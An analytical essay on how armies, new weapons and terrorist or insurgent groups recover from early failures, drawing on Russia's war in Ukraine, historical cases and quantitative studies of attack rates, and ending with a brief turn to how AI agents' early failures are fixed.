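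These forces went in as battalion tactical groups, mixed units of 400 to 600 soldiers with many armoured vehicles and few infantry. Russia had designed them for short, local wars. It had also cut its infantry battalions from an average of 500 soldiers to 345, and many probably had fewer than 280. Russian planners expected to fight mainly with missiles and artillery on a fragmented battlefield, so they saw less need for large numbers of soldiers to hold ground.

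Russia's political leaders were counting on a short war and did not bring units up to full strength. When the first plan failed, Russia had little left for a long war. By September 2022, some of its units near Kharkiv had only 25 to 40 percent of their soldiers, and a Ukrainian offensive overwhelmed them.

Vladimir Putin then ordered a partial mobilisation of about 300,000 people, seven months late by the standards of Russian military planning. Russian soldiers do most of their training in their own units, but the officers who would have trained the newcomers were already in Ukraine. The mobilised troops could hold a defensive line and stabilised the front, but they did not restore the army's ability to attack.

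In the offensive that began in early 2023, Russia attacked in six places at once and took thousands of casualties for very little ground. At the town of Vuhledar, one naval infantry brigade used surprise and good weather to seize several residential buildings, but the other units kept to the original plan and went on attacking where they were failing. Units often fell apart when their leader died, because junior officers and sergeants had learned to carry out plans but not to change them. Ukrainian soldiers laid new mines at night along routes that the Russians had cleared, and caught Russian units there again the next day.

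The one Russian success of those months came from the Wagner Group, a private military company separate from the regular army. Wagner recruited perhaps 40,000 or more convicts and sent them in small groups against the city of Bakhmut. The convicts carried cheap phones loaded with offline maps, and Wagner executed those who retreated. Their repeated assaults wore down the defenders before experienced fighters attacked. Wagner took the city in May 2023, with about five times as much artillery fire as the Ukrainians had. Its side suffered roughly four dead or seriously wounded for each Ukrainian.

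The Defence Ministry copied the idea by forming companies of about 100 convicts, called Storm-Z. It gave them ten to fifteen days of training and attached them to regular units for assaults. The army could now take a fortified position without losing many of its better soldiers or armoured vehicles. It had adapted, but the new units could only push Ukrainian troops from one line to the next.

### Defence, drones and a system for learning

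The Russian army did much better on the defensive. While the battle for Bakhmut tied down Ukrainian troops, Russian engineers built trenches, bunkers and overlapping minefields across the south. Ukraine attacked there in June 2023, hoping at best to reach the city of Melitopol and cut the land route to Crimea. Its first assault failed to break through, and after four months of small infantry attacks its forces were exhausted.

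Ukraine's 2023 offensive failed partly because of Ukraine's own problems. Kofman notes that it split its forces among three fronts, used inexperienced brigades for the main attack, and lacked equipment for breaching minefields. The Russians also took heavier losses than necessary, because commanders insisted on fighting in front of their main lines and counterattacking constantly. Still, an army that had collapsed near Kharkiv nine months earlier had stopped a major offensive.

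Russia also got better at using drones and electronic warfare, which means jamming or deceiving an enemy's signals. According to Massicot, inspectors who made an unannounced check of several hundred Russian electronic warfare systems found that 30 percent were defective. A Russian military journal attributed 60 to 70 percent of the failures of such systems between 2022 and 2024 to malfunctions and the rest to Ukrainian fire, so Ukraine was benefiting from faults that Russia could in principle fix by itself. Kofman found that by late 2023 Russian units were getting better at using drones to find targets and artillery to hit them before they moved.

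These changes came from an organised effort to learn. From 2022 the Russian military posted researchers to frontline headquarters, where they read commanders' logs and interviewed soldiers. Their reports went to the general staff, military academies and arms companies. More than 20 commissions in Moscow now work to put recommendations into practice, and within three years the military made over 450 interim changes to its combat manuals. Disabled veterans became instructors, and manufacturers sent specialists into occupied Ukraine to repair equipment and study how it performed.

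The Egmont Institute's *Beyond Lessons Learned*, a Belgian paper on the Russian forces of 2026, describes a system in which official institutions work alongside volunteers, veterans, private developers and military bloggers, and together shorten the time between a discovery at the front and a change in the army. The paper calls this system more important than any single weapon or tactic. Kofman puts a typical cycle of adaptation in the war in Ukraine at three to four months, after which the other side has usually copied the new tactic or technology. Russia is slower than Ukraine to develop new tactics but good at spreading a solution across a large force.

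The Egmont paper also describes a political ceiling above which nobody can correct the strategy. RUSI's explanation is that Putin's government treats initiative by junior commanders as a possible threat, so it rewards compliance and accepts slow decisions in exchange for control. On this account, the regime wants to keep command rigid, and more experience of war will not change that. Massicot is a little more hopeful about the army, reporting that some junior officers now learn to work out for themselves how to reach an objective. Aleksandr Golts is more sceptical. In the Swedish collection *Russia's Way of War* (SCEEUS, 2025), he argues that combat experience failed to modernise the armed forces at all, because the Kremlin went back to a modified Soviet model.

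By mid-2026 at least 400,000 Russian soldiers had died in Ukraine, and another 600,000 to 800,000 had been seriously wounded. The active force still grew from about 850,000 people before the war to 1.3 million. New assault troops often get no more than two weeks of training. Russia used to attack in groups of six to eight soldiers, but now sends one or two at a time to try to slip between Ukrainian positions. Kofman concludes that the army can no longer manoeuvre on a large scale, which it would need to do to achieve a breakthrough.

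### Is the second year a better guide?

Outside observers have repeatedly misjudged this army. Massicot recalls that most of NATO expected it to win quickly. After it failed, many decided it was close to collapse. Both groups assumed the army would stay as they had last seen it, or thought they had seen it.

Kofman suggested in 2024 that the second year of the war in Ukraine was a better guide than the first to how Russia would fight a long war. The first months depended heavily on an unusual invasion plan and on political assumptions that would not recur in the same form. By 2023 Russia had mobilised, absorbed the early surprises and changed its units and tactics, so its performance depended less on those circumstances. The first year was still useful for judging how Russia might begin a war.

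This argument has held up fairly well. Someone who judged the army by its performance in 2023 would have expected stubborn defence, better use of drones, and slow attacks with heavy losses and few breakthroughs. That is a decent description of the next two years, and a better forecast than the collapse someone might have expected from the army's performance in 2022.

But an assessment made in a war's second year can also go out of date. Mick Ryan wrote in *Russia's Adaptation Advantage* that Ukraine had adapted faster at first but that Russia was now winning the strategic contest to adapt. By late 2026 Russia was losing ground again. NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026) reported that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged Russia to have lost the initiative across the theatre as a whole. For a second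 month Russia had given up more ground than it took. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, from the newsletter Jomini of the West (2026), recorded Russia's sixth net loss of territory in a row in the last week of November, though it was the smallest of the six. The newsletter also judged that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had very likely run out of strength.

In the air the trend was different. Russia made more than 70,000 large attack drones in 2025 and ordered at least 100,000 more for 2026. In early December 2026 it struck Ukrainian cities in daylight three days running, part of what *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (Bern, 2026) described as an intensifying campaign against Kyiv and other cities. The Russian army has become worse at fighting on the ground but better at attacking cities from the air, so an observer who watched only the front line would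 have missed the growing danger to people in Kyiv.

Kofman warned in June 2026 against using Russia's current performance to predict the opening days of a war with NATO. Analysts had made this kind of mistake before, first underestimating Russia's military and then overestimating it. They were slow to notice its reforms after the 2008 war with Georgia and were unprepared for its actions in Crimea and Syria. After Syria, they overcorrected and overlooked problems that had persisted.

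### Finland and the German mistake

The Red Army learned from its failures in the Winter War and recovered. German generals ignored this recovery, but that doesn't fully explain their setbacks in 1941.

The war in Finland strengthened the Germans' existing belief that the Red Army was weak. Stalin had purged tens of thousands of officers in 1937 and 1938, and many German generals remembered Russia's collapse in 1917. A month of Soviet disasters matched their expectations. They had less reason to study the later Soviet breakthrough, which looked like, and partly was, the victory of a huge army over a tiny one.

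Soviet leaders took the war much more seriously. In April 1940 Stalin and senior commanders met for several days to go over what had gone wrong. In May Timoshenko, who had led the successful offensive, became defence commissar. He made training harsher and more realistic, with long outdoor exercises in all weathers. The army restored the rank of general, tightened discipline, and in August stopped political commissars from sharing command with officers. That summer it also began to rebuild the large tank formations it had disbanded the previous November, though more because of the German victory in France than because of the war in Finland.

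This was a good start to the learning loop. The analysis was unusually frank for a dictatorship, and Stalin himself wanted the changes. But spreading changes through an army of millions takes years, and the Soviets had fourteen months between the April meeting and the German invasion. In June 1941 many of the new tank formations lacked tanks, trucks, radios or trained crews. Stalin had also dismissed warnings of the attack. The Red Army fought about as badly as the Germans had predicted, and by the end of the year the Germans had captured around three million of its soldiers.

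So the reforms after Finland cannot be the main reason the Soviet Union survived 1941. Its ability to replace its losses mattered more. It called up over five million reservists within weeks of the invasion. In August Halder noted that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. Soviet workers moved more than 1,500 large factories east, out of German reach. German supply lines grew longer and worse as the army advanced, and the campaign ran into a winter the army had not prepared for. British and American aid became important later. The Red Army eventually learned to beat the Germans in large offensives, but it learned mostly by fighting them in 1941 and 1942, with terrible losses.

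The German generals were largely right about how well the Red Army would fight at first, but they misjudged how long it could last. The fighting in Finland was good evidence about Soviet tactics and leadership, but almost none about how many divisions the Soviet Union could raise after losing the first 200. Russia's survival in the autumn of 2022 also depended at first on numbers, since the 300,000 mobilised troops held the line before the army had learned much.

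### Armies that did not learn

Some armies fail to improve even when they have strong reasons to. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge attributes many such cases to the ruler's fear of a coup. The skill and independent commanders that help an army in war also equip it to overthrow the government. Rulers who fear their own officers more than a foreign enemy therefore tend to promote people for loyalty, restrict realistic training, keep decisions at the top, and stop officers from sharing information with one another. These measures damage nearly every step of the learning loop.

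Talmadge compares armies that had similar resources but different rulers. South Vietnam had plenty of American equipment and training, but its leaders worried constantly about coups, and most of its units fought poorly. North Vietnam was also poor and authoritarian, but its leaders had little fear of their army and let it train and report properly. Iraq's army improved under the same ruler. It performed badly against Iran for years despite its advantages in weapons. In 1986, after Iran captured the Faw peninsula, Saddam Hussein began to give some units better training and more freedom. In April 1988 those units retook Faw in less than two days.

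The Iraqi army had improved by 1988, though in 1985, after five years of failure, an observer could reasonably have said that it did not learn from its failures. The obstacle was a decision by Saddam Hussein, which he reversed when he came to fear defeat more than a coup. Repeated failure is better evidence of a lasting limit when the cause is something nobody can change quickly, such as a small population.

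This may or may not apply to Russia. *Brass tacks*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, also traces Russia's military problems to relations between civilian rulers and the armed forces. Yet Putin has allowed much technical and tactical learning. He restricts command most tightly, where independent officers would worry him most. Talmadge's argument suggests that a serious threat of defeat could loosen these restrictions, while RUSI expects political control to take priority.

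Democracies can also fail to learn. Kuehn describes the US Army in Vietnam as the failure among Hoffman's four cases. It adapted too slowly to keep up with its enemy and with little effect beyond the tactical level, and the changes mostly reinforced its commander's preference for heavy firepower. Murray notes that officers of every rank were asking the right questions between 1964 and 1968, but little changed because President Johnson, his defence secretary and the commander in Vietnam were not asking them.

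### How often armies recover

Cases like these show that armies can recover from a bad start but don't always do so. To forecast recovery, one would want the base rate, meaning how often armies recovered among all those that began a war badly.

Heller and Stofft's *America's First Battles* is the nearest thing to a complete list, though it covers only the United States. It collects studies of the first major battles in nine American wars, including two from the Second World War. *America's Disastrous First Battles* (Demers, 2009), a US Army student paper, reports that Heller and Stofft counted five defeats in the ten battles. The table also shows how each war ended.

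| First battle | Result for the US Army | End of the war |
|---|---|---|
| Long Island, 1776 | Defeat | Won |
| Queenston, 1812 | Defeat | Roughly a draw |
| Rio Grande, 1846 | Victory | Won |
| Bull Run, 1861 | Defeat | Won |
| San Juan and El Caney, 1898 | Victory | Won |
| Cantigny, 1918 | Victory | Won |
| Buna, 1942–43 | Victory | Won |
| Kasserine, 1943 | Defeat | Won |
| Osan and Naktong, 1950 | Defeat | Roughly a draw |
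| Ia Drang, 1965 | Victory | Lost |

None of the five defeats led to a lost war, and the only lost war began with a victory. This doesn't show that first battles don't matter. Even if the five cases were independent, no lost wars in five tries is compatible with a true rate of up to 45%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The cases also come from a country that was usually richer than its enemies and often separated from them by an ocean, so it could survive a bad first battle. Poland in 1939 and France in 1940 did not recover from theirs, and their organised armies were defeated on their own soil within about six weeks.

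Demers's account of the defeats shows that much of a poor start can be temporary. At Queenston the American force was six times larger than its opponent, but New York militiamen refused to cross the river into Canada and a general refused to carry out his part of the plan. *Leadership and Tactics During the Northern Campaign*, a military thesis, finds that the army had learned from its mistakes by 1814, although its leaders mostly blamed circumstances or each other. Honest reporting evidently helps, but an army can learn something without much of it.

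Early success can mislead as well. Before Kasserine, American troops had fought briefly against French forces in Morocco, and they took their performance there as proof that they were ready for the Germans. By contrast, American troops won their first battle of the First World War, at Cantigny, partly because their commanders had studied what the Allied and German armies had learned in nearly four years of fighting.

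### Remembering only the recoveries

People remember armies that failed and recovered more readily than armies that failed and lost. Ellman, a military historian, has written a book that pairs each of nine American defeats with a later success, such as Pearl Harbor with Midway, and Kasserine with El Guettar about a month later. The book can explain how American forces recovered, but it can't show how often armies recover, because it would have left out any defeat that wasn't followed by a success.

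The effect on an estimate can be large. Suppose that 100 armies start badly and 30 of them recover, and that historians write memorable accounts of 90% of the recoveries but only 20% of the other cases. A reader would then know of 27 recoveries and 14 failures to recover, and might conclude that about two-thirds of armies bounce back, when the true figure is 30%. (These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown.)

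Short wars add to the problem, since an army can learn between battles only if the war continues. Weisiger, in *Logics of War*, a study of wars between states over two centuries, finds that leaders who hope for an easy victory usually learn quickly, and with fairly small losses, that they were wrong, which opens the way to a negotiated end. Very long and intense wars are the exception, but most of the familiar stories of armies learning come from them. Only armies that survive the first year reach the second year that Kofman describes. Researchers have fitted trends to the many small attacks of insurgent groups, but armies fight too few opening battles for that.

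*Learning from the Battlefield* (Weisiger 2016) examined what leaders learn from fighting, using data on when each side suffered its battle deaths in every interstate war in a standard database. Wars were more likely to end after more extensive fighting, and countries were more likely to make concessions when their battlefield results had worsened. A short burst of intense fighting did not have this effect. Leaders thus seem to treat a long record as much more informative than a single bloody month, which is sensible if the first month mostly reflects surprise and bad plans. However, the study does not measure whether the losing armies later fought better.

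Watching a few early battles can even make war more likely. Fey (2015), in *Learning to Fight*, proves mathematically that a country unsure of its opponent's strength can observe a limited number of unreliable signals, interpret them rationally, and end up more likely to go to war than if it had seen none. More information does reduce the risk in the very long run. But early on, a cautious government might see its rival lose badly to a small neighbour and demand more than the rival will accept, so even a perfectly rational observer of the fighting in Finland could have become too confident.

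None of these works establishes how often an army that starts badly goes on to fight well. Many armies that fail at first never get a second chance, so an average over all of them would understate the danger from one that does. If an army still has soldiers, factories and territory after its first defeat, it is better to compare it with others that were able to keep fighting. Among those, a poor first month is only weak evidence of how well they fight in the second year.

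## New weapons and attackers that failed at first

An army that starts badly mostly has to retrain the people it already has. But the makers of a new weapon can redesign it or try another one, and a small group of attackers can change its whole method in weeks. Such changes have sometimes turned an embarrassing failure into a serious danger within a year, although some weapons and many groups never became seriously dangerous.

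### Gas at Bolimów and Ypres

On 31 January 1915 the German army fired about 18,000 gas shells at Russian positions near Bolimów, west of Warsaw. It was the first large gas attack of the war, but it had almost no effect because the gas hardly worked in the cold. Max Hoffmann, a German staff officer who watched from a church tower, had expected much more. The Russians seem to have treated the attack as so minor that their western allies learned almost nothing from it.

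Twelve weeks later, on 22 April, the Germans released a different and far deadlier gas near Ypres in Belgium. French and Algerian troops died or fled, and a gap several miles wide opened in the Allied line. The German commanders had thought of the attack as a trial, so they had too few reserves nearby to exploit the gap.

The Germans mostly did not arrive at the Ypres method by learning from the failure at Bolimów. The chemist Fritz Haber was already working on it when the shells failed there. Bolimów was a fair test of one design in one season, but not of gas warfare in general, as Ypres showed within three months. Allied officers also had warnings before Ypres, including one from a German deserter, but mostly discounted them.

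The defenders then adapted, using crude masks within weeks and good ones later in the war. Gas injured about a million people but caused only around 1 percent of the war's military deaths, and it never decided a campaign.

### Tanks from Flers to Amiens

Britain first used tanks in battle on 15 September 1916, at Flers-Courcelette on the Somme. It had 49, but 17 failed to reach the start line. Of the 32 that set off, only about nine led the infantry forward as planned, and the rest broke down, got stuck or fell behind.

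Commanders drew opposite conclusions from this. Within days, Haig, who had been slow to accept the lessons about artillery, asked for 1,000 more tanks. German commanders thought the tank was unreliable and could be stopped by guns, and Germany built only about 20 tanks of its own design during the war.

The German view looked right for a year, as tanks achieved little at Arras in the spring of 1917 and sank in the mud near Ypres that summer. At Cambrai on 20 November, more than 400 tanks attacked over firm ground, and the artillery opened fire only as they advanced, rather than days earlier, which would have warned the defenders. The British advanced as much as five miles in a day through some of the strongest defences on the Western Front. They also lost 179 tanks that day, most of them to breakdowns and ditches, and German counterattacks soon retook much of the ground.

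At Amiens on 8 August 1918, infantry, tanks, guns and aircraft followed a single plan, and the Allies advanced up to eight miles. Even then the tanks were fragile. About 414 fought on the first day, and four days later only six were still in action.

The tank attacks at Flers and Amiens were nearly two years apart. The tanks at Amiens were better models, but much of the difference in results came from having more of them, firm ground and planning. People who dismissed the tank in 1916 were largely right about the machine they saw, but they failed to imagine what an army could do with several hundred tanks.

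### Night bombing after the Butt Report

British night bombing of Germany went badly for more than a year before anyone measured its accuracy. Crews reported that they had hit their targets, and their commanders generally believed them. In August 1941 D. M. Butt, a civil servant, compared the reports with more than 600 photographs that the bombers had taken in June and July. Only one in three of the crews who said they had attacked the target had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, the figure was one in ten.

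Some air force commanders challenged the figures, but Churchill took the figures seriously. That autumn he wrote that it was very disputable whether bombing alone could decide the war. His government still kept the campaign going and paid for heavier aircraft and radio navigation aids. From August 1942, selected crews flew ahead of the others to mark the targets.

The government also made the task easier in February 1942, when it told Bomber Command to aim mainly at the morale of German civilians. In practice this meant bombing whole cities, which are much easier to hit than factories. In July 1943 the bombers killed some 37,000 people in Hamburg.

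Even so, the improvement was not steady. German night fighters shot down so many bombers in the winter of 1943–44 that the long campaign against Berlin failed. Later in 1944 Germany ran short of fuel and lost its early-warning stations in France. By the last months of the war, more than three years after Butt's report, British crews could destroy whole cities and hit much smaller targets, such as oil plants and railway junctions. They were more skilful, but they also faced a much weaker German defence.

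### A weapon that never worked

Gas, tanks and night bombers are well known partly because they overcame their poor starts, so they don't show how often new weapons do. Japan's balloon bombs never overcame theirs. Between November 1944 and April 1945, Japan released about 9,300 balloons carrying bombs to drift across the Pacific on the wind. People found or saw roughly 300 of them in North America. The only deaths they caused there were in May 1945, when one bomb killed a woman and five children on an outing in Oregon.

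Japan had little chance to find out what was going wrong. The US government asked newspapers and radio stations not to mention the balloons, so the Japanese army heard of almost no results and gave up. Accurate reports might not have helped much, because nobody could steer the balloons, and the winds were strongest in winter, when the forests Japan hoped to set on fire were wet.

The British could see what was wrong with their tanks and bombers and had the factories to improve them. The main problem with Japan's balloons was the weather, which Japan had no way to overcome. An observer in 1916 or 1941 would have learned more by asking whether the problems could be fixed than by asking only how bad the first results were.

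### Two attacks in Aden

On 3 January 2000, members of al-Qaeda tried to blow up an American destroyer, USS The Sullivans, in the port of Aden in Yemen, using a boat full of explosives. *Attack on USS Cole (DDG-67)* (Cox, 2020) recounts that the overloaded boat got stuck in the mud and that a crane had to lift it out in plain view. Yet nobody in the United States knew of the attempt until after the later attack on USS Cole.

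The attackers had to change little for their second attempt. They salvaged the boat, refitted it and reused the explosives, according to an FBI account quoted in Fox News' *On this day in history, October 12, 2000, terror attack*. Trebbi, Weese and colleagues (2017) note in *Insurgent Learning* that al-Qaeda had modelled its plan on a 1995 operation by the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka.

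On 12 October 2000, nine months after the first attempt, a suicide boat struck USS Cole in the same harbour, killing 17 sailors and wounding 37. Cox refuses to call the attack successful, since the crew saved the ship and the navy returned it to service. It was still a far more dangerous attack than one that ended in the mud. (The trial of the man accused of planning it opened only in November 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *Trial of accused USS Cole attack mastermind opens at Guantanamo*.)

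Cox points out that 27 American warships had stopped at Aden for fuel and left unharmed before the attack on the Cole. By the calculation behind the rule of three, 27 safe visits are compatible with a risk of up to about 10% per visit. The visits were also weaker evidence of safety than they appeared, because at least one of those ships left unharmed only because the attackers had overloaded their boat.

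### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult with about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, tried for years to kill people with biological weapons and failed almost completely, as Bleek describes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. In early 1990, after a humiliating result in parliamentary elections, the cult released what it believed to be a deadly toxin near the Japanese parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing.

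In 1992 the cult turned to a different biological agent. Its attacks the next year harmed no one, although neighbours complained about the smell. The police collected samples but didn't test them until 1995. After these attacks, the cult went back to the toxin and failed again.

The cult had millions of dollars, its own buildings, a doctor among its leaders and a programme head with graduate training in virology, but its programme still failed. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a harmful agent, and that several other obstacles would have stopped it if it had.

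The cult's chemical programme ran alongside its biological one and also had failures, including several attempted assassinations. But the cult succeeded in producing the nerve agent sarin, which it used to kill eight people in Matsumoto in June 1994 and to attack the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the toll in Tokyo at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured.

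After the cult's biological weapons failed, its leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that American officials had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek doubts that officials had such a plan, but agrees that biological attacks are harder than people often suppose.

Someone who knew all about the cult's biological programme in 1993 could have correctly predicted that it would keep failing, but would have been badly wrong to conclude that the cult was harmless. The failures were poor evidence of how dangerous the cult was, because its members were willing to try other methods. They kept trying after each failure, and according to Bleek the cult grew bolder because nobody punished it for the earlier ones.

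### A formula for attacks that speed up

Individual cases like these can't show how often attackers improve, but insurgents attack often enough for researchers to look for a trend. *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (Johnson, Carran and colleagues, 2011) uses a progress curve, a formula for how the time or cost per success falls as attempts accumulate. Researchers first used such curves to study manufacturing and have also applied them to surgery.

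Johnson and colleagues counted "fatal days", days on which hostile action in a province killed at least one soldier of the American-led coalition. Let *τ*<sub>1</sub> be the number of days between the first fatal day and the second. The *n*th gap is then

*τ<sub>n</sub>* = *τ*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sup>−*b*</sup>

The exponent *b* sets how quickly the gaps shrink. Suppose the first gap is 100 days and *b* is 0.7. Ten to the power of −0.7 is about 0.2, so the tenth gap is about 20 days. If *b* is 0, every gap is 100 days. If *b* is negative, the gaps get longer.

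| *b* | 2nd gap (days) | 10th gap | 50th gap | First ten gaps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 71 | 32 | 14 | 502 |
| 0.7 | 62 | 20 | 6 | 397 |
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 2 | 293 |

Most of the change comes early. With a *b* of 0.7, the second gap is 38 days shorter than the first, while the fiftieth is only about 14 days shorter than the tenth.

The data covered Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq from 2003, both up to the summer of 2010. Only about half the provinces had enough fatal days to fit a curve. Across provinces, *b* ranged from about 0 to above 1, scattered around 0.5. In Iraq, the gaps began to lengthen around the time of the American troop surge.

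The same team published a version in *Science* that year with more data, including 3,143 terrorist attacks worldwide and suicide bombings by Hezbollah and Pakistani militants. According to Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*, the pace of fatal attacks stayed steady in the Afghan provinces of Kabul and Zabul, which the researchers took as a sign that the military was containing the insurgents there.

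A slow start turned out to be little comfort. In Afghanistan, provinces with a long first gap tended to have a high *b*, roughly according to

*b* = 0.91 × log<sub>10</sub> *τ*<sub>1</sub> − 1.25

For a first gap of 30 days, this gives a *b* of about 0.09 and a tenth gap of 24 days. For a first gap of 300 days, it gives a *b* of about 1 and a tenth gap of 30 days, so a province that started ten times more slowly had almost caught up by the tenth gap.

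Some of this pattern is probably an artefact. A province whose first gap was unusually long by chance will tend to have shorter gaps afterwards, even if nobody there is improving. When someone fits a line to scattered points, an error that puts its starting point too high also usually makes its slope too steep. But Johnson and colleagues did use the formula to forecast later fatal days in several provinces, and each forecast used no data from that province except its first gap. Even the worst forecasts had the right order of magnitude, which is impressive over several years but leaves room for large errors.

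### The Red Queen and the Blue King

Johnson and colleagues compare the fight between insurgents and a coalition to a Red Queen race, biologists' term for an arms race in which two species keep adapting to each other. The term comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay in the same place. In their version, the insurgents are the Red Queen and the coalition is the Blue King, and the insurgents sometimes get ahead because they adapt faster than a large army.

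*R* is the insurgents' lead. The real struggle is too complicated to describe, so the model replaces it with a coin toss after each fatal day. Heads adds one to *R* and tails subtracts one. After *n* tosses, *R* is typically about the square root of *n*, or *n*<sup>0.5</sup>, away from its starting point.

In the model, the rate of fatal days is proportional to the lead. If the lead grows as *n*<sup>0.5</sup>, the gap between fatal days shrinks as *n*<sup>−0.5</sup>, so *b* is 0.5. *b* is 1 if the army never responds, because the lead grows by a full step each time, and close to 0 if the army responds to nearly every advance, because the lead stays small. In about half of all runs the army is mostly ahead, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that these runs correspond to the provinces with too few fatal days to fit a curve.

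It's an elegant explanation, but it involves surprisingly little learning. Johnson and colleagues note that the mathematics is the same whether the insurgents get ahead through clever tactics or good luck, so we can't tell from the curve which happened.

*The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a critique on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, objects that the data leave out nearly everything insurgents do. The researchers counted 440 fatal bombings of American soldiers in Afghanistan, while the international force there had recorded at least 21,000 bombs that exploded or that soldiers found. The other 98% included the failures, from which insurgents would presumably have learned. The critique also objects that the model leaves out civilians, and that the researchers dismissed rival explanations after comparing the attacks with lists of events partly drawn from Wikipedia.

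The missing failures matter because fatal days can become more frequent in two ways:

fatal attacks per month = attempts per month × share of attempts that kill

A group that makes 20 attempts a month, 5% of them fatal, carries out one fatal attack a month. It can reach two by doubling its attempts to 40 or by doubling the share that are fatal to 10%. Both changes would produce the same progress curve, but only the second means the group has got better at attacking.

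Trebbi and colleagues examined records of 94,679 events involving homemade bombs in Afghanistan from 2006 to 2014, including the failures. Of the bombs that insurgents had planted, 36,681 went off and soldiers neutralised 43,420, so about 46% worked. The share was about the same in 2014 as in 2006, even though the United States was spending roughly 4 billion dollars a year on research against such bombs. The bombs that went off were also as harmful to coalition troops at the end of the period as at the beginning, although casualties among Afghan forces rose slightly.

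Trebbi and colleagues explain this with a model in which the attackers' chance of success is

*A* ÷ (*A* + *D*)

where *A* is the attackers' capability and *D* the defenders'. If both double, the chance stays the same. Each side also learns from what the other deploys, so money spent on defence today can teach the attackers something for tomorrow. A flat success rate could also mean that neither side changed, but the detailed history rules that out, since insurgents repeatedly found ways round new countermeasures. Without the spending on defence, Trebbi and colleagues argue, the bombs would probably have become more effective.

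This is better evidence for an arms race than the progress curve is, but it also means practice did not make the average bomb more likely to work. If fatal days became more frequent while the success rate stayed flat, most of the increase probably came from more bombs.

### Growth instead of learning

In *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2009) had already proposed a simpler reason why attacks speed up. A journal published their final version in 2012, with a reply to Johnson. They studied 910 groups around the world between 1968 and 2008. The median time to a group's next attack was 124 days after its first attack, 35 days after its twelfth and 21 days after its twenty-fifth. The exponent in their version of the progress curve was 1.0, with an uncertainty of about 0.1.

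Clauset and Gleditsch explain the acceleration by recruitment. A group begins as one small cell. Its first attack attracts attention and brings in recruits, who form new cells. Each cell gets no faster or better at planning attacks, but the group attacks more often because it has more cells. If one cell attacks every 120 days, four cells produce an attack every 30 days on average. Clauset and Gleditsch simulated 10,000 groups on these rules and got an exponent of 1, as in the real data.

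They also tested the idea against estimates of real groups' sizes. Larger groups had carried out more attacks, with shorter gaps between them. But the estimates were rough, in bands such as 100 to 1,000 members, and gave only each group's maximum size. These estimates can show that larger groups attack more often, but not that a particular group sped up because it grew.

The median gap could also fall without any group changing. Groups that attack rarely are less likely to reach a twenty-fifth attack, so the later medians come mostly from groups that attacked often from the start. Growth might also explain only part of an exponent of 1, and learning the rest. Clauset and Gleditsch allow for learning but think it is less important than growth.

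Experience made no visible difference to how many people a deadly attack killed. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups with more than 100 previous attacks killed an average of 5.1. New groups were as likely as experienced ones to commit an extremely deadly attack. Experienced groups killed more people in total because they attacked more often.

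Martens, Sainudiin and colleagues found a partial exception in *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks* (2014). They studied the smaller attacks that groups carried out between very deadly ones, defined as attacks with at least 21 victims. The smaller attacks became more frequent and deadlier as the next very deadly one approached, a pattern that did not appear in groups that never committed one. But the increase in deaths was slight. In their fitted equation, the average number killed falls by about a third of a person, then rises back to almost exactly where it began. The groups that showed this pattern had also already committed at least one very deadly attack, so the finding reveals little about beginners.

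Most groups never became experienced. Clauset and Gleditsch give two conflicting figures, 77% and 87%, for the share of groups with no more than ten recorded attacks. Some of these groups broke up under police pressure or because of internal quarrels. Others gave up violence or were still young when the data ended. Groups that fell apart before their first attack are not in the data, so the true share that ended early must be higher.

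### Danger without improvement

If growth explains most of the acceleration, observers who ask only whether an attacker is learning from its failures will miss much of the danger. A group that makes ten times as many attempts can expect ten times as many successes, even if it corrects none of its mistakes. Its failures might also help it grow if they attract enough attention to bring in recruits.

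The severity figures also count against the idea that beginners need practice before they can do great harm, but they do not rule out learning in cases like the boats at Aden. Clauset and Gleditsch compared only deadly attacks, so they left out first attempts that killed nobody, like the one on The Sullivans. A group might learn a great deal before its first deadly attack and very little after it, and the comparison would not show that early learning.

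Learning seems to help most when a single identifiable fault caused the failure, as at Aden. Aum's biological programme had so many faults that years of trial and error did not help. In Afghanistan, the insurgents had to keep learning just to maintain their success rate.

Clauset and Gleditsch argued that groups cannot mass-produce attacks, because people have to plan each one. They thought better technology and methods could speed a group up, but only modestly compared with new members. They doubted that groups could mass-produce even cyberattacks without advances in general artificial intelligence. AI agents that break into systems unsupervised have already made attacks less dependent on human planning. Someone with a working agent can run a hundred copies without recruiting anyone, so the number of attempts could rise in days by as much as it rose over years in the groups Clauset and Gleditsch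 studied.

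## How AI agents improve after their first failures

An AI agent's early failures can go out of date much faster than an army's, although some kinds have lasted for years. To fix a weakness, an army has to change what thousands of people do, one unit at a time, while a company usually has quicker ways to fix an agent. Some of these work even if nobody finds out what went wrong.

### How a failure disappears

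The most drastic fix is to replace the model. An agent consists of a language model plus the tools and instructions around it, and when a developer releases a better model, everyone who runs the agent can switch on the same day. Every copy of the new model has the same abilities from the start. People can't be upgraded this way, so Russia's army will take years to replace its experienced officers. Because the new model is more capable overall, it may also lack old faults that nobody tried to fix. But every copy also shares any new faults, which spread just as quickly.

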